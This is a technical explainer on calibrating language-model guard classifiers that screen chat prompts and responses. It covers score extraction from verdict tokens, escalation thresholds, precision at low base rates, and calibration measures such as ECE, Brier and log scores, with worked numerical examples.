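# Calibration of Generative Language Models Used as Safety Classifiers

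## Guard models, verdicts and escalation

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a prompt or response is unsafe under a policy. Companies that run chat assistants use guard models to check what users send and what the assistant is about to send back. Most guard models answer in text, typically "safe" or "unsafe", but software can also take a score between 0 and 1 from the same computation and compare it with a threshold. If the score is calibrated, it can be read as a probability, so about 70% of messages with a score of 0.7 are unsafe. An operator can then use the score to decide which messages to pass, block or send to a human reviewer. If the score is not calibrated, it gives the operator at best a ranking of messages from less to more suspicious.

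### One message, from policy to verdict

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that most later guard models follow. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on conversations that an in-house team had labelled by hand. Software inserts every message into a template containing the policy before passing it to the guard model. The template for Llama Guard 4, printed in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, states the task, lists the forbidden categories, reproduces the conversation and ends with instructions for the answer. The example list has 14 categories, from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter, and an operator can substitute others.

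Like any language model, the guard model then computes a score for how well each token (a word or word piece) in its vocabulary would continue the text. It has been fine-tuned to continue with "safe" or "unsafe", each of which is a single token in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so it makes the whole judgement in one step. The word it outputs is the verdict token. After "unsafe", Llama Guard adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for a later version, explains that the probability of the first token can also be used as the probability of "unsafe" and compared with a threshold.

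Suppose the tiger question scores 0.04, and the operator has set an escalation threshold of 0.3 and a blocking threshold of 0.9 (all three numbers are invented). The question passes. A message scoring 0.6 would go to a human or a stronger model, and one scoring 0.95 would be blocked.

OpenAI runs a chain of this general kind. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that flag content in domains such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, that reviews the flagged content. In some of the company's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing power, which is why the smaller classifiers have to select what Safety Reasoner reviews.

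### Judging a prompt and judging a response

The tiger question in the example is harmless, but the assistant replies that the user should steal one from the zoo, which is unsafe because it encourages a crime. Inan and colleagues judge user messages and assistant replies separately because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. Moderation tools built for social media did not make this distinction.

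In prompt classification, the guard model judges the user's message alone. In response classification, it judges the assistant's response, with the user's message as context. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) write these as *p*(*Y* | *X*) and *p*(*Y* | *X*, *R*) in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, where *X* is the message, *R* the response and *Y* the label. Meta's instructions require the template to omit the response when the guard model judges the user, and to include both the message and the response when it judges the assistant.

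A request can also be unsafe even when the response is safe. In a sample from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a user uploads a picture and asks how to steal money from the place it shows, and the assistant declines. The expected output labels the user's message unsafe and the response safe. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a guard model with four verdicts: allow, warn, review and refuse. A proper refusal of a harmful request gets "allow" because the refusal can go out unchanged. "Review" is for cases that depend on a missing fact, such as whether a fire extinguisher with an illegible label suits the fire in the photograph. The guard model learns this middle option as a separate verdict, whereas an operator with a numerical score can widen or narrow the middle range at will.

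All these verdicts are relative to a policy, so a statement that 70% of some group of messages "are unsafe" means that 70% carry that label under a particular policy. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. An operator can count that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares the modes by F1, a single figure that falls with both missed items and false alarms. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scores higher in loose mode, with 82.8 against 68.9 in strict mode. The model is the same in each case, but the people who labelled the two sets applied different standards. Labellers also disagree when they follow the same rules. The annotators in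 He and colleagues' project initially agreed on the right action in 85.5% of cases.

### The main families

Besides Llama Guard, the families that appear most often in comparisons are Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. They differ in size and scope. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Granite Guardian also detects "hallucinated" answers, meaning those with incorrect or misleading information. Several newer models let the operator write the policy in ordinary language. Shieldstral, for example, takes a text and a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it promotes violence.

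| Guard model | Developer | Parameters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | "safe" or "unsafe", then category codes |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", then a category |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 billion | separate labels for the user's message and the response |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3 billion | "yes" or "no" to the operator's question |
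| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | reasoning, then a conclusion under the operator's policy |

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built LLaDA-Guard, which estimates and compares how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, instead of using a verdict token. They argue that training on a single verdict token encourages shortcuts, such as reacting to one alarming phrase, and produces overconfident scores.

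### Calibration and discrimination

A guard model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the items it scores at 0.7 are unsafe, and likewise at every other score. Discrimination is how well the scores rank unsafe items above safe ones, regardless of their numerical values. An example with ten invented messages, three of them unsafe, shows that a guard model can have either property without the other.

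| Messages | Scores from guard A | Scores from guard B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unsafe | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 |
| 7 safe | 0.30 for each | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 |

Guard A is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every message a score of 0.30 and 30% of the messages are unsafe. It is useless for escalation, however, because every message has the same score. Guard B ranks the three unsafe messages above the other seven, and a threshold of 0.96 would classify all ten correctly. But its scores are too high to be read as probabilities. They imply more than nine unsafe messages when there are three, and an operator who trusted them and escalated everything above 0.5 would escalate all ten. An operator with some labelled messages can learn what guard B's scores correspond to, but recalibrating guard A would still leave every message with the same score.

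*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on seven public safety test sets. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, at 12.7 percentage points. Yet it missed 54% of the harmful items, and its confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. When the least confident half of the items went to reviewers, 24.7% of the remaining decisions were still wrong. Gemma-2-9B had a larger gap, 16.8 points, but the same procedure cut its error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%. Gemma's scores were therefore more useful for deciding what a person should review, despite their worse calibration. Among dedicated guard models, Liu and colleagues found a sharper contrast between classification performance and calibration. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on prompts built with jailbreak attacks, which try to get around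 a model's safety training, but its average gap was 34.9 points.

An F1 score does not measure calibration, though developers' announcements can obscure this. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* advertises a "calibrated" score that customers can threshold or rank by. The headline result in the technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), is an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, with the threshold at 0.5. That figure depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, so it would be the same whether the scores above the threshold were all 0.51 or all 0.99.

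### What a flag is worth when unsafe messages are rare

Four rates describe how a guard model performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the model flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. The base rate is the share of all items that are unsafe. Recall is computed only over unsafe items and the false-alarm rate only over safe ones, so neither changes merely because unsafe items become rarer, but precision falls, often drastically.

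Take a service with 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.1% are unsafe. That makes 1,000 unsafe messages and 999,000 safe ones. A guard model with a recall of 80% flags 800 of the unsafe messages and lets 200 through. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 safe ones. Reviewers receive 10,790 flags, and 800 divided by 10,790 is about 7%. Thirteen flags in fourteen are wrong, although the guard model clears 99% of safe messages. In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

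precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same guard model would have a precision of 98.8% on a test set that is half unsafe. Such test sets are common. Hu's is balanced by design, so that a model can't score well by flagging everything. But results on these sets don't show how precise a model will be at a base rate of 0.1%, where precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, as the next figures show with recall held at 80%.

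| False-alarm rate | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 88.9% |

In practice recall does not stay put. A higher threshold lowers both rates together, and how much recall survives depends on discrimination.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) states that deployed classifiers often need a false-alarm rate below 1%, and warns that a rate of 10% would block legitimate requests from millions of users. NVIDIA reported rates of 0.1%, 3% and 6% for its guard model on three sets of image questions that it assumed to be entirely safe. Those sets contain exam diagrams and scanned documents rather than chat traffic, but if the same rates carried over to the service above, the guard model would raise between about 1,000 and 60,000 false flags a day.

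Precision can be low even when the base rate is well above 0.1%. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), language models judged sentences one at a time from collections in which 10–40% were harmful. Recall was often above 85%, but precision was often below 30%, because the models labeled 60–70% of the sentences harmful. The base rate can also determine which model is best. Hu compared six open models by a weighted total of their misses and false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest total even when a miss was weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, although it misses more than half of all harmful items. It had the lowest false-alarm rate of the six, which outweighed its misses because there were 99 safe items for every harmful one.

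In this example, calibrated scores would average 0.074 over the 10,790 flagged messages, because that is the share that is truly unsafe. A guard model that scores most of its flagged messages at 0.9 or higher may rank messages well, but it is not calibrated for this service.

### Where the score comes from

Operators and researchers take scores from guard models in three ways. The token probability is the probability of "unsafe" computed from the model's scores for the possible verdict tokens, as with Llama Guard. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model uses to report its certainty, such as the 1-to-10 rating Hu requested with each verdict. Sampled confidence is the share of repeated runs on the same item that return "unsafe". With five runs, it can take only six values.

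## How calibration is measured

Measuring calibration requires a score for each item in a test set and a label recording whether the item was unsafe. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that most benchmarks already supply what the standard measures need. Yet none of the nine recent model reports they reviewed, including those for GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3, gives a calibration figure.

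The measures are easiest to compare on one set of numbers. Suppose a guard model scores 1,000 invented items and uses only three values.

| Score | Items | Unsafe | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.20 too high |
| 0.60 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.05 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 too low |

In total 350 items are unsafe, so the base rate is 0.35.

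### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items behind each. Real scores take many values, so the evaluator first sorts the items into bins by score, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of unsafe items there:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) · |*s*ₖ − *o*ₖ|

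Here *n*ₖ is the number of items in bin *k*, *N* is the total number of items, *s*ₖ is the mean score in the bin and *o*ₖ is the observed frequency of unsafe items in the bin. In the example, each score has its own bin, and the ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the scores differ from the observed frequencies by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. Each bin is a point, with its mean score on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated guard model's points lie on the diagonal. Scores are too high in bins below the diagonal and too low in bins above it. The example has points below the diagonal at (0.95, 0.75) and (0.60, 0.50), and one above it at (0.05, 0.10). Its scores are too extreme at both ends, which is overconfidence when the score is a probability of "unsafe". Most diagrams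 also include a histogram of the scores, because a point far from the diagonal is weak evidence of miscalibration if its bin contains only five items.

The choice of bins can greatly change a calibration curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one season of daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different curves with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Their alternative derives the bins from the data by sorting the items by score and merging neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the score rises, until no such pair remains. The merged groups are the bins. This procedure always produces the same diagram from the same data, but it assumes that a higher score never means a lower risk.

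Even a perfectly calibrated guard model would produce some points off the diagonal by chance. To estimate how far off they could be, the evaluator can simulate labels by treating each score as the true probability, redraw the diagram many times and shade the range of results. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses these "consistency bands" by default. If the model's curve stays inside the band, chance alone could explain its distance from the diagonal.

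### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score and the log score need no bins, because each item contributes its own penalty. With *p* for an item's score and *y* for its label (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe), they are:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

log score = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

In the example, an unsafe item scored 0.95 adds a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025, and a safe item with the same score adds 0.95², or 0.9025. Averaged over all 1,000 items, the Brier score is 0.170 and the log score is 0.544. Lower is better for both. Interpreting these scores requires a baseline, usually a forecaster that gives every item the base rate. Here, that forecaster would give every item 0.35, for a Brier score of 0.228 and a log score of 0.647, both worse than the guard model's.

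Squared error and log score differ most on confident mistakes. If a classifier gives an unsafe item a 0.001 probability of being unsafe, the squared error is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. The log score, which has no maximum, is 6.9. Lowering the probability to one in a million would hardly change the squared error but would double the log score to 13.8, and at a probability of exactly 0 the log score would be infinite. Evaluators therefore usually cap probabilities just short of 0 and 1.

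This matters for guard models because an unsafe item with a very low score passes without review. Suppose the model had given 20 of the 50 unsafe items at 0.05 a score of 0.001 instead. The Brier score would rise only from 0.170 to 0.172, but the log score would rise from 0.544 to 0.623. The log score is therefore more useful to an operator who worries mainly about confident misses, although a few mislabelled items can dominate it.

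### Proper scores, and why ECE is not one

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they truly believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this for scores where higher is better, whereas lower is better for penalties.

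For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. Take a forecaster who believes that an item is unsafe with probability *p* and reports *q*. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report *q*, and the squared term is zero only when *q* = *p*. For the log score, the expected penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is zero when *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is true only at *q* = *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.9 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.21, and an expected log penalty of 0.76 instead of 0.61.

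Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. Under the absolute difference |*q* − *y*|, a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Tuning a guard model to minimize this penalty would push its scores toward 0 or 1.

ECE has the opposite problem, since vague scores can lower it. If the guard model in the example gave every item the average score of 0.395, the ECE would fall from 0.095 to 0.045, even though the scores would no longer separate unsafe items from safe ones. The Brier score would rise from 0.170 to 0.230. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, for ECE and the other calibration measures known before their work, replacing all scores with their average never increases the error, whatever the labels are.

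They also show that ECE without bins can favor a miscalibrated forecaster over an honest one, who reports the true probabilities exactly. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two of the honest forecaster's scores are the same, so each item forms its own group, with an observed frequency of either 0 or 1, and the measured ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero on a large sample. One who always answers slightly more than 0.5 is miscalibrated but still gets a lower ECE than the honest forecaster.

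Binning reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the two forecasters on *n* items in *m* bins. The honest forecaster's measured error is of the order of √(*m*/*n*), because chance affects every bin separately, while the constant forecaster's is of the order of √(1/*n*), because all its items share a bin. With ten bins, the honest forecaster's measured error is therefore roughly three times as large.

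Developers use these numbers to choose between models, prompts and recalibration methods, and ECE can lead them to choose the less informative option. Hartline et al. and Lu et al. construct calibration measures without this flaw. These measures add up the signed errors in each bin, square the total and divide by the square of the sample size. The expected result is the sum of a bias term, which is zero for honest scores, and a noise term that doesn't depend on the scores. These constructions apply to a fixed test set. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one by one between forecasts, no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. For most evaluations, the simpler remedy is to report a Brier or log score next to the ECE.

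### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score on its own does not show whether a guard model is badly calibrated or just poor at telling safe from unsafe. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*)(*s*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*)(*o*ₖ − *b*)²
- uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate

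Reliability is the calibration error with the gaps squared, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution reflects discrimination. It is large when the share of unsafe items in each bin differs strongly from the base rate, as when most unsafe items are in some bins and most safe ones are in others. Uncertainty depends only on the test set.

In the example, reliability is 0.012, resolution is 0.070 and uncertainty is 0.228, which gives a Brier score of 0.170 after rounding. If the operator replaced the scores 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05 with the observed frequencies 0.75, 0.50 and 0.10, the reliability term would fall to zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.158. No further relabelling of the three scores could lower it, so the operator would then need a guard model that sorts the items better.

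Murphy's formula is exact only if all items in a bin have the same score. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this limit by comparing three versions of the forecast: the original scores, the scores after recalibration with their merging procedure, and a constant base rate. Miscalibration is how much the recalibrated scores improve on the original ones, and discrimination is how much they improve on the constant base rate. This works for any proper scoring rule. For the log score in the example, miscalibration is 0.061, discrimination 0.164 and uncertainty 0.647.

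Another common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. It is 0.81 in the example, and random guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so guard B from the earlier example would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

### A low ECE with almost no resolution

One experiment shows how a score can have a low ECE and still be of little use to a system that acts on it. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model answer 10,705 questions, 81% of them correctly, and scored each answer for its probability of being correct. The system would act on answers that scored above a threshold and send the rest to a person. Escalation uses the same arrangement, but the study's numbers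 do not carry over to guard models, because it tested question answering, not safety, and took nearly all its questions from one reading-comprehension set.

| Source of the score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Answers automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence ("self-score") | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.0% |
| Separate judging call to the same model | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.5% |
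| Average token probability of the answer | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 15.4% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 62.1% |

Ranking by ECE nearly reverses the order of the table. The model's stated confidence took only eight distinct values and clustered near the overall accuracy, which kept its ECE low. A constant score equal to the overall accuracy would have had an ECE of zero. The stated confidence had a resolution of 0.012, less than a tenth of the uncertainty term, which was about 0.16. No threshold on it could select a group of answers that was 95% correct. The trained classifier had three times the ECE, but it let the system handle 62% of the answers alone at that accuracy.

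A model whose scores do not cluster can also have a low ECE without being useful. Alves and Vermeersch tested Laya, a ready-made decision model whose scores spread over the whole range and followed the diagonal closely. Its ECE was 0.07 and its reliability term 0.005, but its resolution was only 0.029, and it could automate just 0.2% of the answers at 95% accuracy. The trained classifier's miscalibration was much easier to fix, since a simple rescaling lowered its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking. Alves and Vermeersch suggest that the same classifier could learn from safety labels, but they did not test this.

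### Confidence in the verdict and the probability of "unsafe"

A guard model that assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.05 gives the verdict "safe" with a confidence of 0.95. Researchers can check whether verdicts are right as often as their confidence implies, or whether items are unsafe as often as the probability of "unsafe" implies. Both checks are called calibration, but they can give different results.

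Suppose a guard model scores 100 items at 0.95, of which 90 are unsafe, and 100 items at 0.05, of which none is unsafe. Its confidence is 0.95 in all 200 verdicts, and 190 of them (95%) are right, so the ECE of its confidence is 0. Both groups fall in the same confidence bin, where overconfidence in the "unsafe" verdicts cancels underconfidence in the "safe" ones. But the predicted probability of "unsafe" is 0.05 too high in both groups, so the ECE of that probability is 0.05.

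If the bins match, measuring calibration by confidence in the verdict can hide error but never add any. When the guard model is overconfident in both verdicts, the errors don't cancel, and in the 1,000-item example both versions of the ECE are 0.095. The published figures for guard models mostly concern confidence in the verdict. Liu and colleagues use it in their formula, and Hu's reliability diagrams start at 0.5 because the confidence in the likelier of two labels can't be lower. For an operator who sets thresholds on the probability of "unsafe", these figures are closer to a lower limit on the error than to an estimate of it.

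Operators who set thresholds need the probability of "unsafe" to be calibrated because each threshold acts on one part of the probability range. If an operator blocks everything above 0.9 in the 200-item example, 10 of every 100 blocked messages will be safe, not the 5 that the scores imply. If an operator sends reviewers every message with at least a 3% chance of being unsafe, the reviewers will also get the 100 messages scored at 0.05, none of which are unsafe. Confidence in the verdict can't replace the probability because messages with a 30% and a 70% chance of being unsafe both get a confidence of 0.7, although the second is far more urgent.

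For models with more than two labels, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) distinguishes "top-label" calibration error, which covers only the predicted label, from "marginal" calibration error, which covers the probability of every label. Suppose a guard model has separate labels for violence, fraud and self-harm. An operator who escalates self-harm at a low threshold needs the marginal error, because self-harm will often not be the predicted label when its probability crosses that threshold.

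### Bins and sample size

Binning can make the ECE too low or too high. Wide bins can make it too low, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error, and they construct a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. On a recalibrated image classifier, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

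Narrow bins on a small test set inflate the ECE, because every chance deviation counts as a positive gap. If 200 test items were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated guard model would have an ECE of about 0.07 on average, because observed frequencies vary widely with only 20 items per bin. With 2,000 items in total, the ECE would still be about 0.02. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect in simulations based on real image classifiers and found that it is worst for perfectly calibrated models. They needed more than 10,000 items to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Hu has about 200 items per benchmark and therefore relies on the ECE of all seven benchmarks pooled.

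These distortions can even change which model looks best. Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier with 5 bins and with 2,000, and the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed. An evaluator can reduce the problem in a few ways:

- Use bins with equal numbers of items. Roelofs and colleagues found these consistently less biased than bins of equal width, especially when most scores crowd together at one end, as guard models' scores tend to.
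- Subtract the part of the error that chance would produce. For the squared error, Kumar and colleagues use a correction of *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ)/(*n*ₖ − 1) in each bin. In the 1,000-item example, this only lowers the reliability term from 0.0123 to 0.0117, because the bins are large. In a bin of 20 items that are half unsafe, it removes the equivalent of an 11-point gap.
- Avoid treating any ECE above zero as proof of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

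Evaluators usually express the remaining uncertainty with a bootstrap interval. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test items, with replacement, recompute the measure, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Hu uses 2,000 repetitions, as do Alves and Vermeersch. For the 1,000-item example, the interval would run from roughly 0.07 to 0.12 for the ECE and from 0.15 to 0.19 for the Brier score. The bootstrap does not remove the upward bias, since each new sample adds chance deviations of its own. The rescaled classifier in the gated-automation study had an ECE of 0.006 with an interval from 0.005 to 0.013, so almost the whole interval lies above the estimate.

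### The region around the threshold

ECE weights each bin by its size, so it can hide errors near escalation thresholds, where there are often few items. The service described earlier receives a million messages a day, and its guard model flags 10,790 of them, of which 7.4% are unsafe. Suppose all the flagged messages score 0.9 and all other scores are perfectly calibrated. The flagged scores are too high by about 83 percentage points, but they make up only about 1% of the traffic, so the ECE is 0.009, which would usually be considered excellent. An operator should therefore check calibration separately among the items near and above each threshold.

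Estimating a classifier's precision requires enough labels on the messages it flags. A random sample of 1,000 messages from this service would contain about 11 flagged messages, too few to distinguish a precision of 7% from one of 20%. If the operator labels 400 flagged messages instead, the 95% margin of error is below three percentage points. To also compute an overall figure, the operator has to weight flagged and unflagged messages by their shares of the traffic.

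Calibration is hard to measure at the low end of the score range, where messages pass without review, because unsafe messages are rare there. If a reviewer checks *n* passed messages and finds none unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand passed messages is unsafe therefore requires labelling about 3,000 of them and finding none unsafe.

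### Splitting the error by true label

Some evaluations report the ECE separately for truly harmful and truly benign items. Hu calls this class-conditional ECE. In that study, the general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B showed the reverse pattern, with 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones.

Llama's scores can't be trusted specifically on harmful items, because nobody knows which items are harmful when the model scores them. Even a perfectly calibrated guard model would show large gaps between confidence and accuracy when items are split by their true label. Suppose it scores 100 items at 0.8, and 80 of them are unsafe. Its "unsafe" verdict is right on all 80 unsafe items, a gap of 0.2, and wrong on all 20 safe ones, a gap of 0.8. Class-conditional ECE still helps show where a model makes confident mistakes. Llama's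 figure was 0.730 because it flagged 85% of benign items, mostly with high confidence.

Splitting the data by something the operator knows in advance, such as the message's language or whether it is a prompt or a response, avoids this problem. A gap within Spanish messages is a real calibration error for those messages, and the operator can correct it.

### Errors in the labels

All these measures assume the labels are correct. If labellers mislabel a random share *e* of items, a group with a true unsafe rate of *p* will appear to have a rate of *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*). With 5% of labels wrong, a group with no unsafe items will appear to be 5% unsafe, and a group with only unsafe items will appear to be 95% unsafe. A guard model that correctly scores these items near 0 and 1 will look overconfident.

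To check the benchmark labels, Hu had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the existing labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.89 and 0.87. On a balanced set, this means each model disagreed with roughly 6% of the labels, so a calibration error of a few points on such data could come from the labels alone.

Test labels can also be consistently stricter or looser than the labels a scorer was trained on. In the gated-automation study, each training question had one accepted answer, while the test questions had several. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single accepted answer too, measured accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, and the trained classifier's reliability term fell from 0.07 to 0.03, although its scores had not changed. A change of policy between training and testing could have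 a similar effect for guard models.

Label errors distort calibration figures most when unsafe items are rare. If labellers mislabelled 1% of the service's million messages, they would mark 990 of the 1,000 unsafe messages correctly, but also 9,990 safe messages as unsafe. Only 9% of the "unsafe" labels would be right. Before trusting a calibration figure on such data, an evaluator should have a second person check the items labelled unsafe, starting with those the guard model scored lowest.

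## The probability of the verdict token

Before a guard model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. The verdict token's probability comes from only two of these logits, the ones for "safe" and "unsafe". Extracting it takes a few lines of code and no extra run of the model. Most published calibration figures for guard models use this probability.

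### From logits to a probability

For the tiger question, the guard model might give "safe" a logit of 20.0 and "unsafe" a logit of 16.8. The software converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities might then be 0.912 for "safe" and 0.037 for "unsafe", leaving 0.051 for all other tokens. Those tokens are not verdicts, so the software discards them and rescales the two labels' probabilities to add up to 1. "Unsafe" then has a probability of 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.912), or about 0.04.

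Liu and colleagues apply this rescaling to every guard model they test, whether its labels are "safe" and "unsafe", "harmful" and "unharmful", or "yes" and "no". The total over the vocabulary cancels out, so the logits *z*ᵤ for "unsafe" and *z*ₛ for "safe" are enough:

*p* = exp(*z*ᵤ) / (exp(*z*ᵤ) + exp(*z*ₛ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = *z*ᵤ − *z*ₛ

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(*z*ᵤ) gives the expression on the right, which is the logistic function of the difference *d*. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves *d*, and therefore the probability, unchanged. Increasing *d* by 1 multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 2.7.

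| Difference *d* | Probability of "unsafe" | Remaining chance of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 in 149 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 15 | 0.9999997 | 1 in 3.3 million |

Logit differences of 5 and 15 give almost the same probability, although the odds differ by a factor of 22,000. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI software, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, so scores above that point become indistinguishable. An operator who may later want to set a threshold among very high or very low scores should store the logit difference as well as the probability.

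If a classifier has a third label, someone has to decide whether to count it as safe or unsafe. For example, if Qwen3Guard assigns 0.2 to "unsafe", 0.5 to "controversial" and 0.3 to "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.7 in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and 0.2 in loose mode, which counts it as safe.

Discarding the rest of the vocabulary usually helps. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared raw and rescaled probabilities as signals of whether a general-purpose model had answered correctly. On yes-or-no reading questions, the raw probabilities of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, and rescaling raised it to 0.788. For GLM-4, another open model, rescaling made almost no difference on average.

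Rescaling the label probabilities to sum to 1 hides cases in which the model was about to write something else. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.0009 and "safe" 0.0001, the rescaled score for "unsafe" is 0.9, which looks fairly confident even though the two labels have a combined probability of only 0.001. Operators can catch such cases by logging the combined probability before rescaling.

### Where the extraction goes wrong

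Some vocabularies have no single token for a label. If "unsafe" is split into "un" and "safe", the software has to multiply the probability of "un" by the probability of "safe" after "un", which is how Xie and colleagues define the score for longer labels. If the probabilities are 0.60 for "un", 0.98 for "safe" after it and 0.35 for "safe" as the first token, the label "unsafe" gets 0.588, or 0.63 after rescaling. Using only the probability of "un" would be a reasonable shortcut here, but not if the model might continue "un" as "unclear". A label can also have different tokens depending on capital letters and leading spaces, such as "unsafe", "Unsafe" and " unsafe", and software that looks for only one of them will miss the probability of the others.

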